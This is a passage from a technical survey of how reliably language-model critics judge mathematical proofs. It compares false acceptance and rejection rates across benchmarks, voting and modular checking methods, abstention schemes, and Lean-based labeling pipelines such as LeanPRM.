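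Each critic graded the proofs twice, using a different rubric each time. The first rubric assumed an expert reader and allowed steps that a specialist would find trivial. The second followed the standards of a course and penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them. The experts used only the first. Gonzalez and colleagues call the rate of accepting flawed proofs leniency and the rate of rejecting valid ones harshness.

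| Critic | FAR, expert rubric | FRR, expert rubric | FAR, course rubric | FRR, course rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | about 9% | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | about 2% | 72.1% | 3.4% |

The two approximate figures follow from the share of proofs each critic accepted and the 67.7% that the experts accepted. The best critic accepted more than a third of the flawed proofs, even with a rubric listing the steps a proof must contain.

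An overall acceptance rate can hide these errors because false acceptances and false rejections partly cancel. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other critic, but it accepted two in five flawed proofs and rejected one in eight valid ones.

Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that critics hardly respond to rubrics, because GPT-5.2 Pro's grades correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under one rubric and 0.67 under the other. This is weak evidence, because the experts never applied the course rubric. A critic that followed it perfectly would disagree with them more, and some of the extra rejections in the last column may come from critics following their instructions. The grades themselves are better evidence, since they hardly changed. The average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, for example, fell only from 0.957 to 0.926. But grades would also change little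 if few proofs used forbidden theorems.

The procedure may also have made the critics look worse, because they had to give a numerical grade before writing their justification. A critic that works through the proof in writing before grading it might catch more flaws. However, Gonzalez and colleagues inspected some runs in which critics could write an analysis, and found that the critics often identified a serious flaw and still gave a generous grade.

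The bias also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average grade was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded 0.14 and 0.15 below the experts, who accepted unstated steps in routine contour integrals. A single error rate for "university mathematics" therefore averages over subjects where the same critic grades too high and subjects where it grades too low.

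These rates are still better than some earlier ones. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a large 2025 evaluation in which language-model judges accepted more than 96% of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Their false rejection rate was therefore below 4% and their false acceptance rate above 75%, about the same as Llama 4 Maverick's rates here. The comparison is rough because the material differed.

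### Precision on lemmas from new papers

Research mathematics has few labeled proofs, so an evaluator may ask experts to check only what a critic has accepted. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) did this for lemmas from preprints posted in the last week of August 2025. A model extracted 376 lemmas and added the definitions and assumptions each one needed, and about 240 of the results were self-contained. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote proofs and then judged its own, accepting between 7% and 12.3%. Experts reviewed 44 of the accepted proofs and confirmed 83% of those by GPT-5, 80% of those by DeepSeek-R1 and 67% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

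These percentages measure precision, and they don't determine the FAR or the FRR because nobody counted the valid proofs among those the critics rejected. GPT-5 accepted about 30 of its 240 proofs, and at 83% precision about 5 of those were flawed. If all 210 rejected proofs were flawed, its FAR was 5/215, or 2.3%, and its FRR was zero. If 100 of the rejected proofs were valid, its FAR was 5/115, or 4.3%, and its FRR was 80%.

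A critic can also have both high precision and a high FAR. In the QEDBench figures above, GPT-5.2 Pro's precision works out to 83%, the same as GPT-5's here, although it accepted 38% of flawed proofs. Its precision was high because two thirds of the proofs it graded were valid.

The samples were also small. The 44 proofs were spread over three models, so each percentage is based on about 15 proofs. If 12 of 15 are confirmed, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 55% to 93%.

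Peyronnet and colleagues expect critics to be at least as reliable on later batches because models have improved, but no experts have checked those batches, and the critics disagree widely. In April 2026, three models judged proofs of 120 new lemmas. GPT-5.5 accepted 37 of the proofs written by Gemini 3.1, while Gemini 3.1 accepted 83, so the two disagreed on at least 46. If GPT-5.5 was always right, 83 of the proofs were flawed and Gemini 3.1 accepted at least 46 of them, an FAR of at least 55%. If Gemini 3.1 was always right, GPT-5.5 rejected at least 46 of 83 valid proofs, an FRR of at least 55%. The first rate is close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 51% FAR on VerifierBench, but both critics may have made errors.

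In *Semi-autonomous mathematics discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. An automated critic working in ordinary language narrowed the candidates, and experts then judged those that remained. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), they counted 13 problems as addressed, five with seemingly new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. This count does not give the critic's error rate, because a problem could be missing from it if the agent found no proof, the critic rejected a valid proof, or an expert found a flaw in a proof the critic had accepted.

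### Flaws that critics miss

Kong and colleagues sorted the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted by type of error. The examples in the table come from their definitions of each type.

| Flaw | Proofs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | 51 | Asserts without proof that an invariant subspace splits along the eigenspaces |
| Calculation error | 15 | Uses the wrong row when computing a probability |
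| Incomplete argument | 14 | Takes limits at points without ensuring that a function is continuous there |
| Misread problem | 11 | Replaces $\lvert x\rvert > M$ with $x > M$, which loses the case $x \to -\infty$ |
| Wrong citation within the proof | 11 | Credits step 4 with an equality from steps 2 and 3 |
| False mathematical claim | 5 | Calls an element transcendental although it is a root of a polynomial |
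| Circular argument | 3 | Assumes something equivalent to the conclusion |

The two remaining proofs misapplied a theorem or fit no category. The pattern is similar for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which accepted 251 flawed proofs, 100 of them with unjustified leaps and 45 with incomplete arguments. These figures cover only the flawed proofs that were accepted, so they don't show which kind of flaw is hardest to catch. Unjustified leaps may account for the most misses simply because they are the most common flaw in the set.

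A reader who checks one line at a time could easily miss a gap, since every sentence in the proof may be true. One of the benchmark's proofs claims to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. It uses calculus to show that any curve where the perimeter is stationary has constant curvature and so must be a circle, then concludes that the circle is the minimum. The expert marked this last step as fatal because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. By the same reasoning, 1 would be the largest positive whole number, since $n^2$ is larger than $n$ for every other positive whole number $n$, so if there were a largest one it would have to be 1.

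A missing assumption is hard to notice for the same reason. One QEDBench problem concerns the dual of a plane graph, a graph drawn without crossing edges. The dual has one vertex for each region of the drawing and, for each original edge, an edge joining the regions on its two sides. The theorem requires the dual to have as many regions as the original graph has vertices, which holds only if the original is connected. Two separate triangles, for example, have 6 vertices, 6 edges and 3 regions (the two insides and the outside). Their dual has 3 vertices and 6 edges, so by Euler's formula it has $2 - 3 + 6 = 5$ regions, one too few. None of the five solutions used connectedness, and an expert gave each 0.5. A model critic gave one of them 0.9, enough for acceptance, and praised its structure.

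Appearance seems to explain little of this. Gonzalez and colleagues suspected that critics grade proofs with dense mathematical notation more generously, and found that Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick did give such proofs higher grades. But the correlations were 0.17 and 0.16, which would account for less than 3% of the variation in grades, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such effect.

Critics also gave partial credit to solutions that deserved none. Some solutions consisted of the problem followed by an error message, because the model writing the proof had failed to return an answer. GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of these 0.25 or 0.5, partly for restating the problem correctly. It also gave 0.25 to a proof about an unrelated topic because the proof was coherent. These grades are below 0.9, so they do not raise the FAR, but they would distort an average grade or a training reward that uses partial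 credit.

### Valid proofs that critics reject

GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the same analysis, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness. In these cases, the critic objected to a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation. In one example of this error, a critic rejects a valid stability argument because it uses a standard linearization without repeating the routine derivation.

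The second kind of wrong rejection comes from a difference in conventions. A critic might reject a proof that generates the Borel sets, a standard family of sets of real numbers, from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both generate the same family. This kind accounted for 5 of the 17 valid proofs that Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected and none of those that GPT-5.5 rejected.

The critics' instructions to judge under-justified steps conservatively probably cause some of their strictness. In a doctoral-level proof, almost any step can look under-justified to a reader who doesn't know what the field takes for granted. This explanation would also fit GPT-5.5's false rejection rate of 47% on doctoral-level problems.

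The LemmaBench results show that a critic's verdict can depend greatly on how it reads a proof. When GPT-5 judged whole proofs, it accepted 106 of its own proofs of 358 lemmas from February 2026. In a separate experiment, it judged each step and accepted only the 55 proofs in which it found every step correct. Peyronnet and colleagues consider the second method too strict, because critics reject small imprecisions that a human reader would ignore. Critics also differed greatly under this method. Of the proofs Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, it accepted 60 itself and GPT-5 accepted 6.

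Some rejections recorded as false may be correct by a stricter standard, because an expert can fill in a step without noticing that the proof omits it.

### Problems whose statement is false

A few QEDBench problems ask for a proof of a false statement. In one algebra problem, a solution claimed that $K[x,y]$, the ring of polynomials in two variables over a field, is a principal ideal domain, a ring in which every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element. This is false because the polynomials with no constant term form an ideal, and a single generator would have to divide both $x$ and $y$, which only constants do. The expert gave that solution zero, but according to Gonzalez and colleagues, nearly every leading critic gave such invented proofs 0.9.

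A minimum spanning tree connects all the points of a network without forming a loop, using links with the lowest possible total weight. One problem asks for a proof that two properties together are equivalent to such a tree being unique, but one direction of the equivalence is false. Gonzalez and colleagues report a solution that gave a valid counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 agreed that the counterexample was right but gave the solution 0.75 because the problem had asked for a proof. Gemini 3.0 Pro took off a tenth of the credit for a similar reason.

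Gonzalez and colleagues read this as critics penalizing the truth, but the case may be less clear. DeepSeek-V3 also credited the solution with showing that the second property alone is equivalent to uniqueness. An expert commenting on GPT-5 Pro's solution to the same problem called that claim wrong, and the solution received 0.25. If the critics were grading that solution, or one that makes the same claim, they deducted credit for a correct part and missed the error. Gemini 3.0 Pro's 0.9 would then be a false acceptance.

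The experimental setup may explain part of this behavior. The critics were instructed to grade only by the rubric, and a rubric for a false statement normally describes what a proof of that statement should contain. The rubric for another problem avoids this. The problem asks for a proof that the number of alternating permutations of $1, \dots, n$ equals an alternating sum over permutations counted by their descents, the places where the next number is smaller. This is false for $n = 2$ because the permutation 12 has no descent and 21 has one, so the sum is $1 - 1 = 0$, but there is one alternating permutation. The rubric includes the fact that the sum vanishes for even $n$ and requires a complete solution to deal with it.

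A critic without such a warning has to detect for itself that the statement is false. A formal checker would have caught this error, as long as the translation was faithful. The invented algebra would not have proved the statement, and the counterexample, written in Lean, would have refuted it.

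## Making a critic stricter or more lenient

The previous section gives error rates for critics that read a proof once, with fixed instructions. A user can change the instructions, combine several readings, split the proof into parts, or let the critic decline to certify a result. Most of these changes lower one error rate and raise the other, so a change is useful if it prevents many more errors of one kind than it adds of the other.

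### Strict instructions

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on olympiad-level proofs written by language models and graded by human experts. Each model judged the proofs under three prompts, one of which, GIMO, demands a strict check of every step. Under GIMO, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many valid ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. Balanced accuracy averages the results on valid and flawed proofs, so a fall that large, alongside fewer false acceptances, means that GPT-5.2's false rejection rate (FRR) rose by roughly 50 points or more.

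Naik and colleagues suggest that a model reading a proof step by step can miss its overall structure, which often resolves an apparent local inconsistency. They also warn that a false acceptance rate (FAR) near zero is weak evidence of skill, since a critic can achieve one by calling most proofs incorrect without reasoning about them.

### Requiring every pass to accept

Another way to make a critic stricter is to run it several times and accept a proof only if every pass accepts it. Suppose that one pass accepts a valid proof with probability $b$ and a flawed proof with probability $a$, and that passes are independent. Then $k$ passes all accept with probability

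$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{valid}) = b^k, \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{flawed}) = a^k.$$

Both probabilities shrink with every added pass, so the FAR falls and the FRR, which is $1 - b^k$, rises. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting had $b = 0.789$ and $a = 0.267$ on VerifierBench. With eight passes,

$$0.789^8 \approx 0.150, \qquad 0.267^8 \approx 0.000026.$$

The critic would accept only about one flawed proof in 39,000, but it would also reject 85% of valid proofs. Acceptance would be very strong evidence, multiplying the odds that a proof is valid by about 5,800 instead of 3, but rejecting so many valid proofs would make the critic useless for most purposes.

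A softer rule accepts a proof if at least $m$ of $k$ passes do. For a valid proof the probability is

$$\sum_{j=m}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{k-j},$$

and for a flawed proof the same formula holds with $a$ in place of $b$. If passes really were independent, voting would be an easy win. Two votes out of three would cut GPT-5.5's FRR from 21.1% to 11.5% and its FAR from 26.7% to 17.6%.

### Why repeated passes make the same mistakes

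Passes by one model on one proof are not independent in this sense, because some proofs are harder to judge than others. Let $p$ be the chance that the critic accepts a particular proof on one pass. Across all valid proofs, $p$ averages $b$. The chance that $k$ passes all accept a valid proof is the average of $p^k$, which is at least $b^k$ and equals it only if every valid proof has the same $p$.

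In an invented example with the same single-pass rates, the critic accepts 75% of the valid proofs on every pass and has a 15.6% chance per pass of accepting each of the others. It cannot detect the errors in 20% of the flawed proofs, so it accepts those on every pass, and it has about an 8.4% chance per pass of accepting each of the other flawed proofs. The table compares this critic with one whose passes are independent.

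| Rule | FRR, independent | FAR, independent | FRR, example | FAR, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 21.1% | 26.7% | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| 2 of 3 accept | 11.5% | 17.6% | 23.4% | 21.6% |
| 3 of 4 accept | 19.8% | 6.1% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| All 8 accept | 85.0% | 0.003% | 25.0% | 20.0% |

In the example, requiring unanimity raises the FRR by four points instead of 64, but the FAR never drops below 20%, however many passes the user runs.

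Real critics behave more like the example. Naik and colleagues measured self-consistency, the share of proofs on which three runs of the same prompt give the same verdict. On one of their datasets, the small model Qwen3.5-35B had a balanced accuracy of 75.5%. If each run were an independent draw with that chance of being right, three runs would agree on about 45% of proofs. The actual runs agreed on 76.8%. Different models can also make the same mistakes. For example, four models all mislabel the same 26 proofs, which the next section discusses.

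### Training a critic for eight unanimous passes

Kong and colleagues use the unanimity rule to grade proofs for their benchmark. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the small open model that had accepted most of the flawed proofs on VerifierBench, and they accept a proof only if the model accepts it in all eight passes. They tested each stage of the work on 94 proofs kept out of training.

| Stage | FAR | FRR |
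|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| Reward for the right verdict and reasons | 27.9% | 33.9% |
| More expert-labeled hard proofs | 20.2% | 43.2% |
| Repaired proofs added | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| All eight passes must accept | 15.0% | 20.6% |

The fourth row shows the effect of unbalanced training data. Most of the hard proofs that experts labeled were flawed, so the model learned to reject proofs, and its FRR rose to 43.2%. To correct this, Kong and colleagues had models rewrite flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and kept the rewrites that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 judged correct. This added about 1,200 valid examples to roughly 2,000 expert annotations. The FRR fell by more than half, while the FAR rose by only 2.8 points. Some of that rise may come from wrong labels, since models rather than experts certified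 the repaired proofs, and those models accept more than a quarter of the flawed proofs on VerifierBench.

If the eight passes were independent, requiring all eight to accept would cut the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to about 19% and the share of flawed proofs accepted from 23.0% to almost zero. The measured shares were 79.4% and 15.0%. Unanimity therefore removed about a third of the false acceptances while raising the false rejection rate by only two percentage points, but the model still accepted some flawed proofs all eight times.

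The test is small: the percentages are consistent with 34 valid and 60 flawed proofs, of which the final critic misjudged 7 and 9 respectively. The Wilson intervals are 10% to 37% for its FRR and 8% to 26% for its FAR. A single reading by GPT-5.5 had a higher FRR and a higher FAR on the same proofs.

### Three of four and two of three

Two benchmarks of theoretical computer science use milder rules. *TCS-BENCH* accepts a proof if at least three of four passes by Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, accept it. Each pass also gets the published proof for comparison. Experts judged 50 proofs correct and 50 incorrect, and the critic agreed with them on more than 90% of the 100. It therefore made at most nine errors, and if all nine were false acceptances, the FAR would be 18%. The paper calls these proofs held-out, but its account of the prompt's design suggests that the prompt was tuned automatically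 on the same 100, so accuracy on new proofs may be lower.

*TCSAlgBench* requires at least two of three GPT-5.5 passes to accept a proof, and each pass sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. An earlier step checks that each result the proof cites matches its source. Requiring two of three is more lenient than requiring all three, and the benchmark's five-run measure is more lenient still, because it counts a theorem as proved if the critic accepts any one of five separately generated proofs. A critic that accepts each flawed proof with probability 0.176, the figure for two of three in the table of independent passes, would accept at least one of five flawed proofs 62% of the time.

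The benchmark's results limit how bad this can be. The best agent reached 25.4% over five runs. If every attempt were flawed and the critic accepted each independently, an FAR of 5.7% would produce that total. Either the critic's FAR on these proofs is far below its rate on VerifierBench's deliberately hard cases, or its false acceptances tend to fall on the same theorems.

### Different prompts instead of repeated ones

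If repeated passes miss the same errors, passes that look for different things should have fewer misses in common. Naik and colleagues tested this in their study of model size. Averaged over prompts and datasets, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. The smaller models were up to about 25% less self-consistent than the frontier models. They rejected valid proofs about as often, but their average false acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher.

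A critic can be self-consistent without being accurate, since one that accepts every proof never changes its verdict. If a critic has low self-consistency, though, the verdict a user gets depends partly on chance.

Naik and colleagues examined individual mistakes and found that a model often repeats a proof's bad inference and endorses it, or invents a missing justification and accepts the proof as if the author had supplied it. Model critics can therefore repair an argument silently, as Lean provers do. One prompt uses this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair needs specific changes.

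That prompt is one of 12 that a coding agent wrote to catch errors, using 140 flawed proofs. GPT-OSS-120B found the right error in 108 of these proofs with the strictest prompt alone, and in 137 with at least one of the 12. But some of these prompts rejected up to 37.3% of valid proofs, so rejecting a proof after any single objection would give an FRR at least that high.

The agent then searched for a set of prompts and a voting threshold that balanced the two errors. The resulting method makes 12 calls, five with the same general grading prompt and seven with specialized prompts, such as one that checks the conditions of every theorem the proof cites. The proof passes if at least eight calls accept it. This method raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. GPT-OSS-120B reached an FAR and an FRR of 14% each on IMO-GradingBench,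 although GPT-5.2 at high effort had an FAR of 5% there without voting.

Two comparisons suggest that variety among the prompts matters. Running the best single prompt 12 times and voting was less accurate and less self-consistent than using the mixed set, and merging all the prompts into one long prompt did about as well as the ordinary prompt. The IMO-GradingBench figures are probably slightly inflated because that dataset includes the 200 proofs on which the agent tuned the prompts, so the gains on the other two datasets are better evidence.

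### Checking a proof in pieces

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* changes what each pass reads. It borrows the structure of a formal proof and keeps the language informal:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and a prose proof of that conclusion, and names the other modules it relies on. These links may not form a loop, which rules out circular arguments. The instructions forbid the model to repair anything.
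2. Another call compares the modules with the original and sends back any that change the meaning. The rewriter gets at most three attempts.
3. A separate call checks each module. It sees the module's premises, conclusion and proof, along with the statements that the module cites, which it takes as true. If the proof fails, the call classes the problem as a genuine gap, an acceptable omission or an error with a small local fix.
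4. A final call, the calibrator, receives all the objections, the original proof and a description in words of how strict to be. It dismisses objections that are pedantic or that the rewriting caused, and gives the verdict.

The whole procedure can run several times, and an error found in any run counts against the proof.

The student's proof about even numbers shows why splitting a proof into modules helps. Its first module would have the premise that $m$ and $n$ are even and the conclusion that $m = 2k$ and $n = 2k$ for the same $k$. The checker is given little else, so it is unlikely to miss that the definition of even gives a separate number for each of $m$ and $n$. The next module, which derives $m + n = 4k$ from that conclusion, is correct. The calibrator then uses its stated strictness to decide whether the student chose a letter carelessly or proved only a special case.

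On three benchmarks, the authors compared this method with a direct critic, which reads the whole proof at once. Here recall is the share of known errors that a critic finds, and precision is the share of its objections that match a known error.

On Hard2Verify, the olympiad-level benchmark of Pandit and colleagues, both methods used GPT-5.4 mini and found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs. The modular method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof, so it had higher precision at the same recall. The modular method also had much higher recall, but not always higher precision, at judging only whether a whole proof is flawed.

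ArxivMathGradingBench consists of preprints whose authors later corrected an error. With the same small model and eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors and raised several objections per paper that matched no known error. The modular method found more of the known errors and raised fewer unmatched objections. Some unmatched objections may be correct, so the measured precision is a lower bound. The benchmark has 100 papers according to the main text, but an appendix describes a final set of 35, which would make the comparison much less certain.

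Both methods used GPT-5.5 on FirstProofGradingBench, the set of 16 refereed research-level proofs described earlier. In a single run, the modular method had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the direct critic. Further runs raised the modular method's recall to 0.71 and barely changed the direct critic's. The referees had found 24 errors in total, so the single-run difference in recall is about three errors.

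The calibrator was essential. When the researchers kept the same module reports but told the last call to treat every objection as genuine, the method did worse on Hard2Verify than the direct critic. Close reading of small pieces produces many objections, which the calibrator has to sort. Splitting the proof did not explain the gain by itself either. A variant that checked each original step in its own call, with the full solution in view, needed about 56 calls per proof to match the recall that the direct critic reached with one.

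### Certifying only some answers

A critic can also abstain when it is unsure. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, built a system that does this. It judges worked answers to expert questions, mostly in mathematics, rather than proofs of given theorems, so its figures apply only loosely to proof checking.

Theoria rewrites an answer as a series of states, each listing what the solver has established so far. Each change between states needs one justification, which may be a citation, a computation or a fact in the problem. A model critic then checks whether that justification accounts for the entire change, so an unstated assumption should show up as an unexplained addition. Another model reviews each rejection and overrides it only if every objection is pedantic. If a step still fails after a limited number of repairs, Theoria declines the answer.

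On 185 questions from a checked subset of an exam called Humanity's Last Exam, Theoria certified 105 answers (56.8%), of which 96 matched the answer key, a precision of 91.4% (Wilson interval 84.5% to 95.4%). The solver had answered 83.8% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would already have given a precision of 83.8%. Counting by the solver's original answers, Theoria certified 8 of the 30 wrong ones and declined 58 of the 155 right ones, for an FAR of 27% and an FRR of 37%. GPT-5.5 had an FAR of 27% and an FRR of 21% on VerifierBench, though that material was different. On 65 graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified 34 answers, 33 of them correct, and declined 26 of the 59 right answers.

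A much simpler method did as well. Saldivar and Slivinski had Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex each give every answer a confidence score, and certified the 105 answers with the highest scores. Precision was 92.4% with Claude Opus and 93.3% with Codex. Theoria did better than a single overall reading by the same model on 95 short proofs with one planted error each, catching 90 errors while the overall reading caught 79. Most of the difference came from the 32 errors that were hidden premises, of which Theoria caught 29 and the overall reading caught 20.

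The three methods made different mistakes on the exam questions. Theoria and Claude Opus each certified about nine wrong answers, and only two were the same. Saldivar and Slivinski therefore tried voting across the methods:

| Rule | Certified | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three certifies | 140 | 125 | 89.3% |
| At least two certify | 109 | 102 | 93.6% |
| All three certify | 67 | 65 | 97.0% |

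Requiring two of three votes certified four more correct answers than Codex did alone, with the same seven errors. The strictest rule certified 13 fewer wrong answers than the most lenient one, but also 60 fewer correct ones.

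## Lean's verdicts and model critics' verdicts on the same material

Lean and a model critic can each accept or reject the same proof, so there are four possible combinations of verdicts. Each combination can occur whether the proof is valid or flawed.

| Lean | Critic | If the prose proof is valid | If the prose proof is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Both are right | The formal version is too weak or repairs the argument, and the critic missed the flaw |
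| Accepts | Rejects | The critic is too strict | The critic found a flaw that the formal version hides |
| Fails | Accepts | The translation or the prover failed | The critic missed the flaw |
| Fails | Rejects | Both are wrong, probably for unrelated reasons | Both are right, but may object to different steps |

In most disagreements in the studies below, the Lean check fails and the critic accepts the proof. According to *ProofGap* (2026), a benchmark of single proof steps, a formal check on a whole proof can fail because of a logical error in the prose, a wrongly translated goal or a failure of the prover. The critic is wrong to accept the proof only if the prose contains an error, so counting these disagreements doesn't show which method made more errors.

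### How LeanPRM labels prose proofs

The largest comparison comes from *LeanPRM*, a project to train critics without paying people to label proofs. It used about 17,800 theorem statements already written in Lean, mostly competition-style problems in algebra, inequalities and number theory. For each statement, a model wrote one proof attempt in numbered steps, pairing every sentence of prose with the Lean line that carries it out. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an earlier portion.

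The model never saw Lean's response. With feedback it would have repaired its mistakes or given up, and the researchers wanted the mistakes. The pairing also means that a Lean error points to one sentence. After Lean has compiled the attempt, a second model call reads the steps and the error message and chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Correct.** The code compiled, and the prose describes the same mathematics.
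- **Mathematical error.** The call names the first failing step and assigns it one of ten error classes.
- **Repair.** The mathematics is sound but the Lean code has a surface error, such as a misplaced parenthesis. The call gets one chance to fix the code.
- **Discard.** The statement is ill-posed, the output is malformed, or the prose and the code describe different arguments.

The pipeline labels the first failing step and every later one "incorrect". It does this without a Lean proof that any step is false, so it can mislabel sound mathematics when the code is bad. In one attempt to prove that $2^d - 1$ divides $2^n - 1$ if $d$ divides $n$, the third step used the true fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but the Lean code cited Mathlib's lemma in a form that the installed version did not accept. The pipeline labeled that step and the two after it incorrect.

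The researchers also removed text that would reveal a label, such as the word "unjustified" in a failing step. They filtered with a word list, so some hints remain. In one training example, the proof needs a number larger than an arbitrary bound $N$, uses 1, and describes the next step as "the weak point of this attempted construction". A critic could learn to look for such phrases instead of checking the mathematics.

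### A blind audit of 99 proofs

To check the labels, the researchers gave 100 of the proofs to Claude Opus 5 without the labels and asked it to name the first incorrect or unjustified step, if any. It returned 99 usable answers.

| Label from Lean and the second model | Critic found no error | Critic found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (52 proofs) | 51 | 1 |
| Incorrect (47 proofs) | 20 | 27 |

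The critic agreed with 78 of the 99 labels. In 20 of the 21 disagreements, it accepted a proof that Lean did not. The audit therefore supports the "correct" labels much better than the "incorrect" ones. The Wilson interval for the share of labels the critic disputed is 0.3% to 10% for "correct" labels and 30% to 57% for "incorrect" ones.

If the critic was always right, 71 of the proofs were valid and 20 of them were wrongly labeled invalid, a false rejection rate of 28%. If the labels were always right, the critic accepted 20 of 47 flawed proofs, a false acceptance rate of 43%. Both rates are plausible, since LeanSide rejected 27% of the student proofs that experts had judged correct, and the critics on VerifierBench accepted between 26% and 62% of flawed proofs.

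In a second audit, Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes and judged whether each step was true and adequately justified by the steps before it. The researchers call four of the ten error classes formalization-side, meaning that the fault lies in the Lean code, and the other six mathematical.

| Class of the first failing step | Side | Judged sound | Share of all failures |
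|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in the wrong direction | Formalization | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Misapplied library theorem | Formalization | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other | Formalization | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Misused automation | Formalization | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound | Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

The critic judged sound 77% to 93% of the steps in each class of formalization-side failure. These classes make up 35.8% of all failures, so if the 47 proofs had the same mix, about 17 of them failed for formalization-side reasons. At the rates in the table, the critic would have passed about 14 of those 17, which would account for most of the 20 disagreements.

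The researchers then deleted every proof whose first failure came from the formalization, which reduced the collection from 13,007 proofs to 10,634, of which 6,370 are labeled "correct" and 4,264 "incorrect". The accuracy of this cleaning depended on how well the second model had classified the errors. Leang and colleagues' MAGENTA has a model make a similar distinction after each failed proof, but a wrong answer there leads to an extra attempt, while in LeanPRM it leaves a wrong label in the training data.

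### Were the remaining steps sound?

Even in the two mathematical classes, the critic judged 13 of 30 steps sound. The researchers say that most of these steps are correct, but that their Lean code failed for formal reasons and the second model misclassified them. If the same is true of all six mathematical classes, about 43% of the remaining "incorrect" proofs (some 1,850) have a wrong label on their first flagged step. The Wilson interval for the share of steps judged sound in the two audited classes together is 32% to 56%.

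The critic may instead have missed real flaws. Its verdicts ranked the error classes in the expected order even though it was not shown them, so they carry some information, but a critic can do that and still accept many flawed steps. The audit's instructions should have made the critic less lenient, because they revealed Lean's verdict by stating that a proof checker had flagged the step.

Alternatively, the steps may be true but unjustified. The critic's instructions required justification that a strong grader would accept. The second model's definition of an unjustified assumption is a claim that the preceding steps don't support. Careful readers can apply these standards to the same sentence and disagree, as human graders do. Inequality bounds leave less room for disagreement, because a numerical search can usually find a counterexample to a false bound. Testing the 13 bounds that the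 critic passed would at least show how many are false.

Unfinished proofs could explain some of the disagreements without either side having misjudged the mathematics. When an attempt stops before reaching its conclusion, the pipeline labels the last step incorrect. One such attempt ends by letting $S$ denote the sum of some numbers $a_i$. That step is correct, so a critic who sees only it and the steps before it should pass it, but the proof is still invalid. Any such steps among the 13 would look like errors in Lean's labels even though the verdict on the proof was right.

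No human judged the disputed steps. Anthropic developed both the models that wrote the proofs and the critic that audited them, so the critic may find the same shortcuts obvious as those models did. The researchers note that a single judge model checked the classification on a sample.

### LeanPRM-Bench and the proofs that four critics mislabel

LeanPRM-Bench tests critics from both Anthropic and OpenAI on a held-out set of 100 proofs labeled correct and 100 labeled incorrect. A critic gets a proof right only if it labels every step as the benchmark does, so for an incorrect proof it must place the first error at exactly the right step. Averaged over three runs, Claude Sonnet 5 got 71.7% of the proofs right, GPT-5.6 Sol 75.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 78.3% and Claude Opus 5 80.3%. The OpenAI model's score is within the range of the three Claude scores, so there is no clear sign that Claude models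 have an advantage in judging Claude's proofs.

In their original runs, all four critics disagreed with the label on the same 26 proofs and agreed with it on 128. If their errors had been independent, with the accuracies above, all four would have been wrong on fewer than one proof in 200 and right on about 68 proofs. Either some proofs mislead every critic in the same way, or some of the labels are wrong and the critics agree because they are right.

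The published account gives the split between valid and flawed proofs for only eight of the 26, those that a critic trained on LeanPRM labeled exactly. Six of the eight have the label "incorrect" and two "correct", so at most 24 of the 26 can come from the 100 proofs labeled incorrect. On the other 76 or more of those 100, at least one commercial critic, without seeing the label, put the first error at the same step where Lean had failed. Proofs in LeanPRM average about 14 steps, so this agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. It suggests that fewer than 43% of the flagged steps are sound, and that Claude Opus 5 missed some real flaws or gaps in the audit. The inference is loose, because an overly strict critic can object to the same terse step that Lean's automation could not verify, and because the audited steps came from only two of the six mathematical classes.

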